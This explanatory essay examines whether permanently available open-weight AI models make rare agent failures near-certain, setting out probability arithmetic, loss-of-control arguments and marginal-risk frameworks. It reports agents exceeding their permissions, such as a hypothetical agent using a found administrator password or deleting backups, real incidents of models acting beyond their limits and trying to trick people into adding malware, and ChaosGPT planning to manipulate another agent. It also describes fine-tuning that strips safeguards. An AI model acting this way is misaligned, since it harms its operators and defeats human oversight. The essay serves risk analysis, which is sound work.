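# Open-weight AI models that stay available forever, and the build-up of rare agent failures

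## Open weights, agents and the kinds of harm at issue

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly use closed models, which run only on systems that the developer controls or licenses. A company that runs a closed model for customers can monitor how they use it, correct it or withdraw it, but it cannot do this to other people's copies of a model whose weights it has published. Most of the worry about those copies has been that malicious people will misuse them. A newer worry is that agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on real computer systems with little human supervision, sometimes do harmful things nobody asked for.

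### Weights and what publishing them allows

A language model calculates which token, or short piece of text, is likely to come next. Software splits the input into tokens, turns each one into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic to produce a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers by which the calculation multiplies at each layer. Developers set them through training. The model predicts the next token in enormous quantities of text, and after each batch a procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Further training then rewards good answers and completed tasks. The model's abilities and flaws are both stored in the weights.

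Model weights take up surprisingly little storage space. Qwen3.8 27B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion weights, which at one byte each would fit on a memory stick. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, which would fill most of a portable hard drive. The larger model uses about 104 billion weights at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), but all 2.8 trillion must be kept in fast memory, so running it takes a server full of specialised chips. Only people who have such hardware, or can pay to use someone else's, can run it.

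A developer publishes weights by putting the files on a public site, usually Hugging Face, under a licence. People often call the released model open source, but the training data and code usually stay private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The weights are enough for the risks discussed here, since they are what a person needs to run the model.

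Publishing a model's weights changes who can run the model. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July 2026, demand overwhelmed its computers within three days and it stopped taking new subscribers. Krywko (2026) explained in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights would let other organisations host and modify the model. A company that runs a model for others is called a provider, and a popular open-weight model has many. More than two dozen companies offer GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, according to *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a running comparison by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Each provider can monitor its own customers and cut them off, but it has no control over other providers or over customers who download the weights and run the model themselves.

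Publishing a model's weights also lets people change the model. Fine-tuning, which continues the training on new examples, needs far less computing power than the original training. Developers have used it to build more than 170,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of Hugging Face's autumn survey, *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Most of these variants are presumably harmless and useful. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour even when the person doing it doesn't intend it. They add that anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable protections outside the model, such as input and output filters.

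### Why nobody can take a release back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model that ran ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published and which people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If evaluators had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have deleted the files and posted a corrected version, but the copies people had already downloaded would have kept working as before.

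A downloaded model runs without a connection to its developer or a permission check. Anyone with a copy can upload it elsewhere, and fine-tuned variants keep most of the original weights. A licence can forbid certain uses, but enforcing it in court requires knowing who is running which model. Corrections help only the people who choose to install them. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls this asymmetry a defining feature of the risk. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.AI, which publishes some of the strongest open-weight models.

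Casper and colleagues accept that a model becomes much harder to access when providers stop serving it, particularly if it is too large for most people to run. "Available forever" therefore means only that copies persist. How many people still run an old copy years later will depend on cost and on what newer models offer. The developer will struggle to find out, since it cannot see this use.

### Agents and runs

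A model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, often called a harness, connects it to tools and lets it take one action after another. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) describes a test set-up in which a model can execute code and browse the web in a loop while it works on tasks such as preparing a presentation. The operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent and gives it its tools and task.

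Suppose an online shop uses a coding agent with access to its servers. An engineer tells the agent that the job that totals each day's orders has failed three nights in a row, and asks it to find out why and fix it. The harness sends this message to the model along with a list of tools for reading files, running commands and editing code. The model's first output is a command that displays the job's log. The harness executes the command and appends the log to the text, so that the model's next output can depend on it. The log shows that the disk is full. The agent lists the largest folders, deletes what look like leftover temporary files, restarts the job, checks the totals and writes the engineer a short account. Everything from the request to the closing message is one run. It may take forty steps and ten minutes, and the engineer may see only the closing message.

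Now suppose the folder held the only backup of the customer records. Or suppose the agent's account had no permission to delete files, but the agent found an administrator's password in the log and used it. The engineer did not ask for either action and would have refused both. Each is an agent failure, meaning harmful conduct by an agent that its operator neither asked for nor wanted.

The damage from such a failure depends heavily on the access the operator has granted. The same agent could not have deleted anything if it had only had permission to read files. Once the weights are public, the developer has little influence over what access operators grant, and a small business in a hurry will probably not choose very carefully.

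If the shop in this example rents a closed model, the text of every step passes through the provider's machines. The provider might notice a stolen password in use, suspend the account, and then alter the model so that other customers' agents stop doing the same thing. If the shop runs downloaded weights on its own servers, it is its own provider and has to notice the problem itself. It can still stop the agent like any other program, at least while somebody is watching and the program is still on a machine the shop controls. But nobody can stop another operator from starting the same model somewhere else.

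### Three sources of harm

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses a model to cause, as when a criminal has a model write malware. Open weights make this easier because users can remove the safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable them. Tse and colleagues name unmonitored misuse among the major concerns about open release. Researchers developed the idea of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what would exist without it, to address misuse.

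In an agent failure, the operator wants legitimate work done, and the harm comes from how the agent does it. In the summer of 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that two models under test had carried out potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, the models tried to trick people into adding malware to an open-source software project. Both models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, were closed. The case is therefore evidence that capable agents can fail in this way, but it doesn't show whether open weights make failure more likely.

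Official risk classifications separate misuse from failure, under various names. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "malicious use" from "malfunctions". Malfunctions include loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Tse and colleagues distinguish misuse from accidents, and they describe two ways in which open release can cause accidents. First, fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the examples are harmless. Second, many applications rely on the same few models. If a shop, a clinic and a bank all use weights with the same flaw, their agents may fail in the same circumstances. Failures that share a cause in this way are correlated failures.

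Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control off their list because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. The rest of the subject depends partly on this judgement, which is based on the evidence available in 2026 and comes from a group that includes a developer with an interest in the answer.

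The remaining case is an operator who deliberately lets an agent loose. Someone might give an agent a vague and ambitious goal, some money and an internet connection, arrange for it to keep running, and walk away. They might do this out of curiosity, as a stunt, or because they believe AI systems ought to be free. The operator has chosen to let the agent act without control but has not chosen what it then does, so the case lies between misuse and agent failure. It is closer to misuse if the operator hopes for damage, and closer to ordinary failure if the operator expects an amusing experiment and gets something worse. Neither of the two classifications above has a category for it. The case matters for open weights because a provider could close such an operator's account, whereas someone with the files and the hardware needs nobody's agreement. It also matters because the person best placed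 to stop the agent has decided in advance not to.

Carelessness does not put an operator in this group. An engineer who switches off the prompts that ask her to approve each command, because they slow her down, still only wants the agent to make the repair. If the agent then wipes the backups, that is an agent failure. What follows is mainly about failures like this, which happen during legitimate work. Agents that people deliberately let loose are a harder, related case.

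### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, leads Artificial Analysis's ranking with a score of 46. Tencent's Hy4 follows at 35, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 33 and GLM-5.3 at 32. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scores 31, and Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, scores 26. Mistral released that model, which has about a trillion weights, in late October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranks Ergo first among American open-weight models and puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed model. Popularity does not closely track strength.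 Qwen3.8 27B scores only 20, but it collected likes on Hugging Face faster than any model before it, and it is small enough to run on a single powerful workstation.

Developers build these models to work as agents. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* describes that model as "agentic" and intended for long coding jobs and office work, and TechNode reports that K3.1 Pro had additional training for long-running agent tasks. The available figures suggest that operators use them this way. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many open and closed models, accounts that the service classes as agentic produced 76% of traffic in October 2026, up from 8% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). That share covers open and closed models together. But the two most heavily used models in late November both came from DeepSeek,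 according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), so it would be odd if open-weight models handled little of the agent traffic.

Anyone who obtains an open-weight model can run it as an agent for as long as copies exist, and each run carries some chance, perhaps tiny, of a harmful failure. Does permanent availability make even a very rare kind of failure almost certain to happen somewhere? If so, how much should that count when a developer decides whether to publish the model?

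## The argument that rare failures become near-certain

The argument for near-certainty is that although any one run of an open-weight agent will almost certainly do no harm, a harmful failure somewhere becomes very hard to avoid if operators all over the world keep starting runs for as long as copies of the weights exist. Similarly, a lottery ticket almost never wins, but most big lotteries produce a winner because people buy so many tickets.

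### Where the argument comes from

In *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Andrew Dickson observes that most research on keeping AI systems under control assumes an operator who takes some basic precautions. That assumption is reasonable for a large AI company running its own model, but much less so for everyone in the world who can download one. Dickson concludes that loss of control in open models is at least as serious a danger as loss of control inside the companies, that it is far harder to prevent, and that nobody has a workable plan for preventing it. Dickson also reasons that as long as the public can get one powerful model, the risk is roughly what it would be if every model of similar ability were open. Most of the researchers Dickson asked were less worried, mainly because they expected trouble to appear first in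 the stronger closed models.

A second post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”…* (2025), criticises forecasts that leave out open models. In the discussion below it, Dickson wrote that once open models have the abilities that alarm developers in one of those forecasts, a loss of control "will be essentially guaranteed". Dickson predicted that some operators would use few safeguards or none, and that others would hand over control on purpose. Dickson restated the argument in 2026.

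Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming and other dangerous behaviour in AI models, reached a similar conclusion with an argument that does not depend on open weights. In its *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) expect profit and rivalry to push people into giving AI systems more and more access, until some system has everything it would need to cause a loss of control. They call this a "state of vulnerability". Either misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals people did not intend, or a pure malfunction, meaning that it breaks in some way nobody foresaw, could then trigger the loss of control. Their example of a pure malfunction is an odd string of characters that early GPT models had almost never encountered. When asked what the string referred to, a model explained the word "distribute".

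A vulnerable society would stay safe for good only if neither kind of spark ever occurred, which Stix and colleagues think is highly improbable. Solving misalignment would not be enough, since nobody can prove in advance that a complex system will never malfunction. Every change in a system's abilities, surroundings or permissions creates a new opportunity for things to go wrong. They conclude that every deployment risks a spark unless somebody can guarantee that the chance of one is zero.

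They plotted twelve scenarios from the literature by severity and by how hard each would be to reverse, then distinguished three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some damage but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only at great cost. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. Their warning about the dice concerns the bounded and strict degrees.

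Stix and colleagues argue convincingly that nobody could prove a vulnerable society safe. Citing the precautionary principle, they then conclude that people should assume loss of control will come. That may be good advice for planners, but they give no probabilities, and a danger that nobody can rule out may still be unlikely.

### The premises

Neither Dickson nor Stix and colleagues set the argument out as a list of steps. In its strongest form, for open-weight models, it goes like this:

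1. Nobody can recall published weights or stop everyone who holds a copy from running them.
2. Over time, operators will run the model as an agent a very large number of times, with many different tools, instructions, permissions and levels of supervision.
3. Each run has some chance, above zero, of producing a given kind of agent failure.
4. The runs are separate enough for these chances to add up, and the chances do not shrink fast enough to keep the total small.
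5. In some of these failures, nobody will stop the agent before it does serious harm.

Serious harm from an agent failure is therefore almost certain to happen somewhere, even if the chance in any single run is tiny.

The claim that nobody can recall the weights is the most secure, because downloaded copies need nothing from the developer. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to keep the most capable models closed, someone else can connect such a copy to tools and run it as an agent without the developer knowing. In the *Playbook*, Stix and colleagues want to use testing, constant monitoring and limits on what a system may do to keep the spark from doing damage. This remedy is harder to apply to open weights, because each operator has to do all of it and some won't.

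### Repetition and variety

A large number of runs makes a failure more likely through repetition and through variety, and the two work differently.

Suppose the job that totals the online shop's daily orders breaks often, and the shop always uses the same agent to repair it, with the same instructions and access. The runs will still differ a little, because the software picks each token partly at random and the log is never quite the same. Nearly every time, the agent deletes only temporary files. Very rarely, an unusual log and an unlucky choice of tokens lead it to delete the customer backups. Each run is another chance for this to happen. If the software always picked the most probable token and the log never changed, every run would repeat the first, and running the agent again would add no risk.

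Different operators set up the same model in different ways. One lets its agent read files but not delete them, another gives its agent the administrator's password, and a third accidentally weakens the model's safety training by fine-tuning it on old customer emails. Some of these set-ups may fail a thousand times as often as others. Dickson thinks people will probably try every possible use of AI agents at least once, however risky. If so, the most reckless operator's behaviour matters more than the average operator's.

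Dickson's example is ChaosGPT. In April 2023 someone took Auto-GPT, an early program for turning a language model into an agent, and gave it the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, the user chose a "continuous" mode, in which the agent runs until it has finished. It searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961. It started a second AI agent to do more research, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then planned to trick the other agent into ignoring its programming. When that failed, it went back to searching Google. By the time Vice reported on it, its only effect on the world had been two tweets posted to an account with 19 followers.

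One of the first things anybody did with Auto-GPT was tell it to destroy humanity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* (2023). The newsletter treats this as an example of the "unilateralist's curse", a problem that arises when many people can each take a harmful step alone and only one of them has to do it. If somebody builds an AI capable of severe harm, one person asking it to cause that harm is enough.

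ChaosGPT is limited evidence about open weights. It ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official interface, as The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports, so OpenAI could have cut it off. It was also not an agent failure, because the operator asked for destruction. It does illustrate the variety of things people will try, since someone very quickly tried even this absurd set-up. It also illustrates a limit on the argument, because GPT-3.5 had no means of destroying humanity, and a million people could have given it the same goals with the same result. Dickson expects more such experiments with stronger models, and some operators running agents without safeguards in financial markets or cyber attacks in the hope of money or power.

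### The arithmetic

Let *p* be the failure rate, meaning the chance that a single run produces the failure in question, and let *n* be the number of runs. A run avoids the failure with probability 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the chances for any other, then the probability that all of them avoid it is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The rest is the probability that at least one run fails:

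P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is almost exactly e^(−*p*), where e is about 2.718. This gives a simpler version:

P(at least one failure) ≈ 1 − e^(−*np*)

The product *np* is the expected number of failures, which is the average number that *n* runs would produce.

Suppose that one run in a million fails. After a million runs the expected number of failures is one, but the chance of at least one is only 63%, because some sets of a million runs will contain several failures and others none. After 3 million runs the chance is 95%, and after 10 million it is over 99.9%. An operator who starts ten runs a day would need about 270 years to reach a million. A thousand such operators would get there in a hundred days and pass 10 million within three years. Each of them could reasonably regard the agent as safe, even though the group should expect about ten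 failures in those 10 million runs.

The chance of a failure depends only on the failure rate multiplied by the amount of use, so a hundredfold increase in use cancels a hundredfold improvement in safety. In a passage Dickson quotes, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues that open models should cause less unintentional harm because many people can examine them. If he is right, openness lowers the failure rate, but this only delays the first failure unless the rate falls faster than use grows.

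Once a failure is close to certain, the chance of at least one is a poor measure of how bad things are. At a rate of one failure in a million runs, halving use from 10 million runs to 5 million lowers that chance only from 99.995% to 99.3%, but it cuts the expected number of failures from ten to five. For deleted backups, the expected number is more useful, because losing five databases is better than losing ten. The chance of at least one failure matters most when a single failure would be a disaster. Dickson is concerned with that case, and argues that even one loss of control of a powerful system, anywhere, could be catastrophic for the whole world.

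Some researchers already use the expected number in this way. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes tests in which each language model answered a set of 90 prompts repeatedly, giving 9,000 answers in total. The paper multiplies the share of unsafe answers by the number of questions a deployed model would receive. Two models with similar scores on ordinary safety tests may differ tenfold or more in expected failures. The tests covered chat models, not agents, and the totals depend on the definition of an unsafe answer. Agent failure rates also depend on the definition used. Counting every unrequested change to a file would give a high rate of mostly trivial failures, while counting only a lasting loss of control may give a rate too low to measure.

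Longer runs also give agents more chances to fail. If every step carries the same small chance of failure, a run of 400 steps is about ten times as likely to fail as a run of 40. The risk may grow even faster than the length of the run. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after a mistake. The study covered ordinary errors, so it gives no direct evidence about harmful conduct. But if harmful conduct follows the same pattern, the failure rate per run will rise as operators give agents longer jobs.

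### When nobody knows the rate

The formula still holds when runs have different failure rates, as long as the rates vary independently from one run to the next. In that case, *p* is the average rate. Suppose careful operators start 999 of every 1,000 runs, and their runs fail once in 100 million times. Reckless operators start the rest, and theirs fail once in 1,000 times. The average failure rate is then about one in a million. Reckless operators cause about 99% of the failures, so a developer who tested only careful set-ups would underestimate the overall rate a hundredfold.

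The result changes when all runs share the same uncertainty. Suppose researchers believe there is a 90% chance that a model's agents never produce a certain failure under any set-up, and a 10% chance that they produce it once in 100,000 runs. The average rate is one in a million again. But every copy has the same weights, so either all copies have the flaw or none do. In 10 million runs, there will be about a hundred failures if the flaw is present and none if it is absent. The chance of seeing any failure is therefore only about 10%, and more runs will not raise it.

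| Runs | Expected failures in both cases | Chance of at least one if the rate is known to be one in a million | Chance of at least one if the rate is 90% likely to be zero and 10% likely to be one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 6% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% | 10% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% | 10% |

For any given average failure rate, shared uncertainty about the rate makes it less likely that any failure will occur. It also makes a first failure more worrying, because that failure would be a sign that many more are on the way. The average is still enough to estimate total damage, but not to claim that a failure is nearly certain, which requires good reason to believe that the rate is above zero.

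The argument can fail even if the rate is not exactly zero. A language model assigns some probability to every possible next token, so strictly, hardly any behaviour is impossible. But nobody will ever see a behaviour whose chance is one in 10^50. Suppose the 90% in the example stands for a rate of one in a billion instead of zero. The chance of a failure is then still only about 11% after 10 million runs, but it reaches 67% after a billion. Whether a tiny rate counts as zero therefore depends on how much the model will be used.

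There is strong evidence that some kinds of failure happen at a rate above zero. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, discusses three incidents in which OpenAI or Anthropic models broke through their limits and acted on real systems without anyone's specific authorisation. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, told *Scientific American* that agents from several developers had repeatedly taken unauthorised routes that looked useful. He thinks this suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training, but adds that the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable. These were closed models, but there is little reason to think open models of similar ability would be free of the problem.

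These incidents do not establish how often an agent would permanently escape everyone's control, which is a different kind of failure. A few tests without such a failure cannot show that its rate is zero, either. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that 20 tests without a failure are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of almost 14%. Estimating the rate of very rare failures takes other methods and far more data.

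Failures in different runs can also be linked. Suppose thousands of agents built on the same weights misread the same faulty software update on the same day. Their failures would come together, after a long period in which the model had seemed safe. At the same average failure rate, clustered failures happen on fewer occasions but do more damage each time. When agents hand work to one another, one agent's rare deviation could also pass to the next, which *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* compares to an epidemic. Estimating the chance of an outbreak would require data on how often deviations start, how often agents come into contact, how often other agents adopt the deviation and how quickly agents recover. This kind of contagion affects how many failures follow the first but doesn't make the first more likely.

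### Unlimited time

If a failure has a fixed rate above zero, the chance of avoiding it shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows without limit. But keeping weights available forever doesn't guarantee endless runs, because the weights can exist without anybody running them.

If the runs are independent and the expected number of failures, added up year by year, grows without limit, a failure is certain in the long run. This result is called the second Borel–Cantelli lemma. If the total levels off, so does the chance of a failure.

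Suppose a model fails once in a million runs, that operators run it a million times in the first year, and that use halves every year after that. However long the files survive, the total will stay below 2 million runs, the expected number of failures below two, and the chance of at least one failure below about 86%. If use starts at 100,000 runs and halves every year, that chance stays below about 18%. If use stays at 100,000 runs a year, the chance passes 95% after about thirty years and keeps rising.

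The total number of runs can grow without limit and still grow too slowly to matter. Suppose the model has 100,000 runs in the first year, half as many in the second, a third as many in the third, and so on. The total has no upper limit, so a failure is mathematically certain, but the chance of one would take about six trillion years to reach 95%. In practice, the risk depends mainly on how many runs operators start while the model is still worth using, and old models tend to lose users to newer ones.

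As new models are released, the total for all open models could keep growing even if the total for each one levels off, because operators who abandon one model will often move to another, which may have the same kind of flaw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar point about releases in general, that small increases in risk can add up over time to a substantial one. But a developer deciding on a single release controls only its own share of the total for all open models.

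### What the arithmetic leaves open

The formula works for any event, whether a deleted folder or the end of civilisation, so the result depends on which event *p* describes. Suppose again that one run in a million produces a failure, that someone stops nine failures in ten before they do serious damage, and that one in a thousand of the rest grows into a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10 billion per run. After 10 million runs, a failure is almost certain, but the chance of a catastrophe is only 0.1%. It would take about 30 billion runs to bring that chance to 95%. These numbers are invented, and different ones could make a catastrophe far more likely. The example shows why evidence that agents sometimes misbehave does not by itself establish the conclusion that Dickson and Stix and colleagues fear.

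Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) accepts much of the argument, including that nobody can permanently secure an open model against loss of control, but expects the threat of an AI takeover from open models to be limited.

Four quantities in the argument have to be estimated from evidence. The failure rate has to reflect how operators actually set up agents, including careless setups. Exposure depends on how many runs a model will have before people stop using it. The chance of stopping a failure depends on whether a person or software notices in time and can still act. Severity is the harm that follows when a failure isn't stopped.

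## The argument that only added risk counts

The accumulation argument concerns the total failures that agents built on an open-weight model will cause. Many researchers and officials think that anyone deciding about a release should instead consider how much more harm it will cause than keeping the weights private. If the online shop would otherwise have rented a closed agent that would have deleted the same backups, publishing the weights did the shop no extra harm. The harm that a release adds is called its marginal risk, and the situation without the release is called the baseline.

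### The six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the argument that only added risk counts into a method. They thought researchers disagreed about open models partly because they made different assumptions and often assessed the models without comparing them with anything. For example, an open model can give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but the same information is already on the internet. Most of the group of 25 were academics, but a few worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

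They adapted the method from threat modelling, which computer-security experts use to work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst goes through six steps for each kind of misuse:

1. Threat identification: say what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out and who that would be. A lone hacker has different means from a government.
2. Existing risk: find out how much of this harm already happens without open models.
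3. Existing defences: find out what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Evidence of marginal risk: look for harm that open models add and that the existing defences would miss.
5. Ease of defence: consider how defenders could respond to the added harm, perhaps by using open models themselves.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: state what the conclusion depends on, such as how fast models will improve or how cheap they will be to run.

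An open model can cheaply write thousands of scam emails, each tailored to its victim. But scammers sent such emails before open models existed, and email services filter them whether a person or a model wrote them. If the filters catch both kinds equally often, this ability adds less harm than it seems to.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse against the six steps. Only Thiel and colleagues' study of computer-generated child abuse images covered every step. Among the others, Gopal and colleagues' 2023 study of biological weapons clearly described how untrained people might obtain a dangerous virus, but did not compare the help an open model gives with what people can find online.

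Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study can still be right. They argue that these studies do not, on their own, establish that open models add risk. Some of the studies were not designed to compare open models with anything, and one dated from 2019. The count is therefore good evidence that research on added risk was thin in early 2024, but very little evidence about how large the risk was.

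### Two worked cases

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps themselves to two kinds of misuse and reached opposite verdicts.

Kapoor and colleagues also considered automated vulnerability detection, in which an attacker uses software to search for security flaws in other software. Attackers have long had tools for this, some of them free. Defenders use the same tools to find and repair flaws first, and many companies pay outsiders to report them. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded at this with an open model. Closed models could do similar work. When the researchers showed a piece of faulty code to ChatGPT and to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, both spotted the flaw. A closed provider would also struggle to police this use, because a request to find flaws may well come from the software's owner. The researchers judged the marginal risk low, assuming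 that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. Models in 2024 were far weaker at this work than today's, so that judgment needs fresh evidence.

The other case was fake intimate images of real people. Before open models, people made them with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older software to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But someone can fine-tune an open image model on photographs of a particular person, and once that version is in circulation, people with no skill can use it. The developer of a closed model can block such requests, while users of an open one can easily get around the blocks. Victims had already come forward. The defences also looked weak. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody could stop them spreading, and the most promising measures were to remove the images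 and the fine-tuned models from websites. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable.

Nobody could recall the weights in either case, so irreversibility alone did not decide the verdict. It also depended on whether someone could still prevent the harm after release. A company can repair a flaw in its software before an attacker uses it, but a person whose face appears in a fake image has no comparable way to protect herself. The method does not automatically favour openness, and someone worried about agents could use it to argue against a release.

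### What the framework leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as "the extent to which these models increase societal risk by intentional misuse" beyond closed models or existing technology. All seven of their examples involve a person who wants the harm or profits from it. In the threat identification step, the analyst specifies who that person is and what resources they have. When the shop's agent deletes the backups, there is no such person, because the engineer wanted a repair.

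The paper says in a footnote that it does not consider the "speculative AI takeover scenarios" that some people have linked to open models. It also says that its framework covers known risks and does not account for "unknown unknowns", meaning risks that nobody has thought of yet. The paper does not offer the framework as a complete guide to release decisions, because the framework has no way of weighing the added risk against the benefits of openness or the drawbacks of keeping a model closed.

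These were sensible limits for a paper about misuse in early 2024, when agents could do little. But the framework is not evidence that the marginal risk of agent failures is low, because Kapoor and colleagues never assessed that risk.

### How a government and a company used it

The US government took up the idea within months. President Biden had ordered a report on open models, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, wrote it. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) treats a risk as marginal only if it is greater for open models than for both closed models and other technology, such as search engines. For decisions about restricting future releases, the new models must also add to the risk from weights that people can already download.

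NTIA quotes the "intentional misuse" definition from Kapoor and colleagues in its chapter on social harms. Its discussion of public safety considers two risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and help with cyber attacks. Yet the report's glossary lists evasion of human control, alongside weapons and hacking, as an example of what makes a model dangerous. NTIA also warns that malicious people could misuse models in ways that make control harder, but it never assesses loss of control as a risk in its own right.

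NTIA does briefly consider one kind of unintended harm, in which a company building an application on an open model accidentally introduces a security weakness. It regards this as easier to prevent than deliberate harm, because the company doesn't want the weakness either. The same reasoning could apply to agents, and I find it somewhat persuasive. The shop would gladly pay for a tool that protects its backups, whereas a criminal would try to remove such protections. But the shop has to know about the danger and act on it, and the engineer in a hurry may do neither.

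NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence to either restrict open weights or rule out restricting them in future, and it advised the government to keep monitoring them. It also made two points that people who cite the marginal-risk idea sometimes forget. The existence of equally unsafe models does not by itself make it wise to publish another, and evidence of a serious risk may emerge only after a developer has released the model that causes it.

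OpenAI used similar reasoning in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss-120b. Developers had often assessed a new open model by counting how many dangerous requests it refused, although an attacker can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore used OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

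The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. To improve its biology skills, they trained it to browse the web while answering expert questions and to find errors that another model had planted in laboratory instructions. To improve its hacking, they gave it 264 puzzles from hacking contests, in which a player breaks into a deliberately weak system to find hidden text.

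Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most tests an existing open model did about as well as the version OpenAI planned to publish. The retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 on every hacking test, and the extra training barely helped. None of the models could complete the exercises in simulated computer networks without hints.

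Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk. They had not retrained the rival open models to be dangerous, so the comparison probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added in biology. An internal OpenAI committee reviewed the decision to release and agreed that even the retrained gpt-oss had not reached the High level, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

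This was a careful test of misuse, and much better than counting refusals, because it measured what the model could do after somebody had trained it for harm. The accumulation argument depends on how often a model does harm when nobody wants it to, and a model that is unable to help make biological weapons can still delete customer records. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that gpt-oss might have unintended effects in areas they did not measure. They also left out self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from the High level and that more training would not change this much.

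### The moving baseline

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in their opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI's decision rested on "a moving target" and had no external oversight. They write that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Their complaint about oversight is a little too strong, since the non-profit SecureBio helped run some of the biology tests, but OpenAI made the final decision itself.

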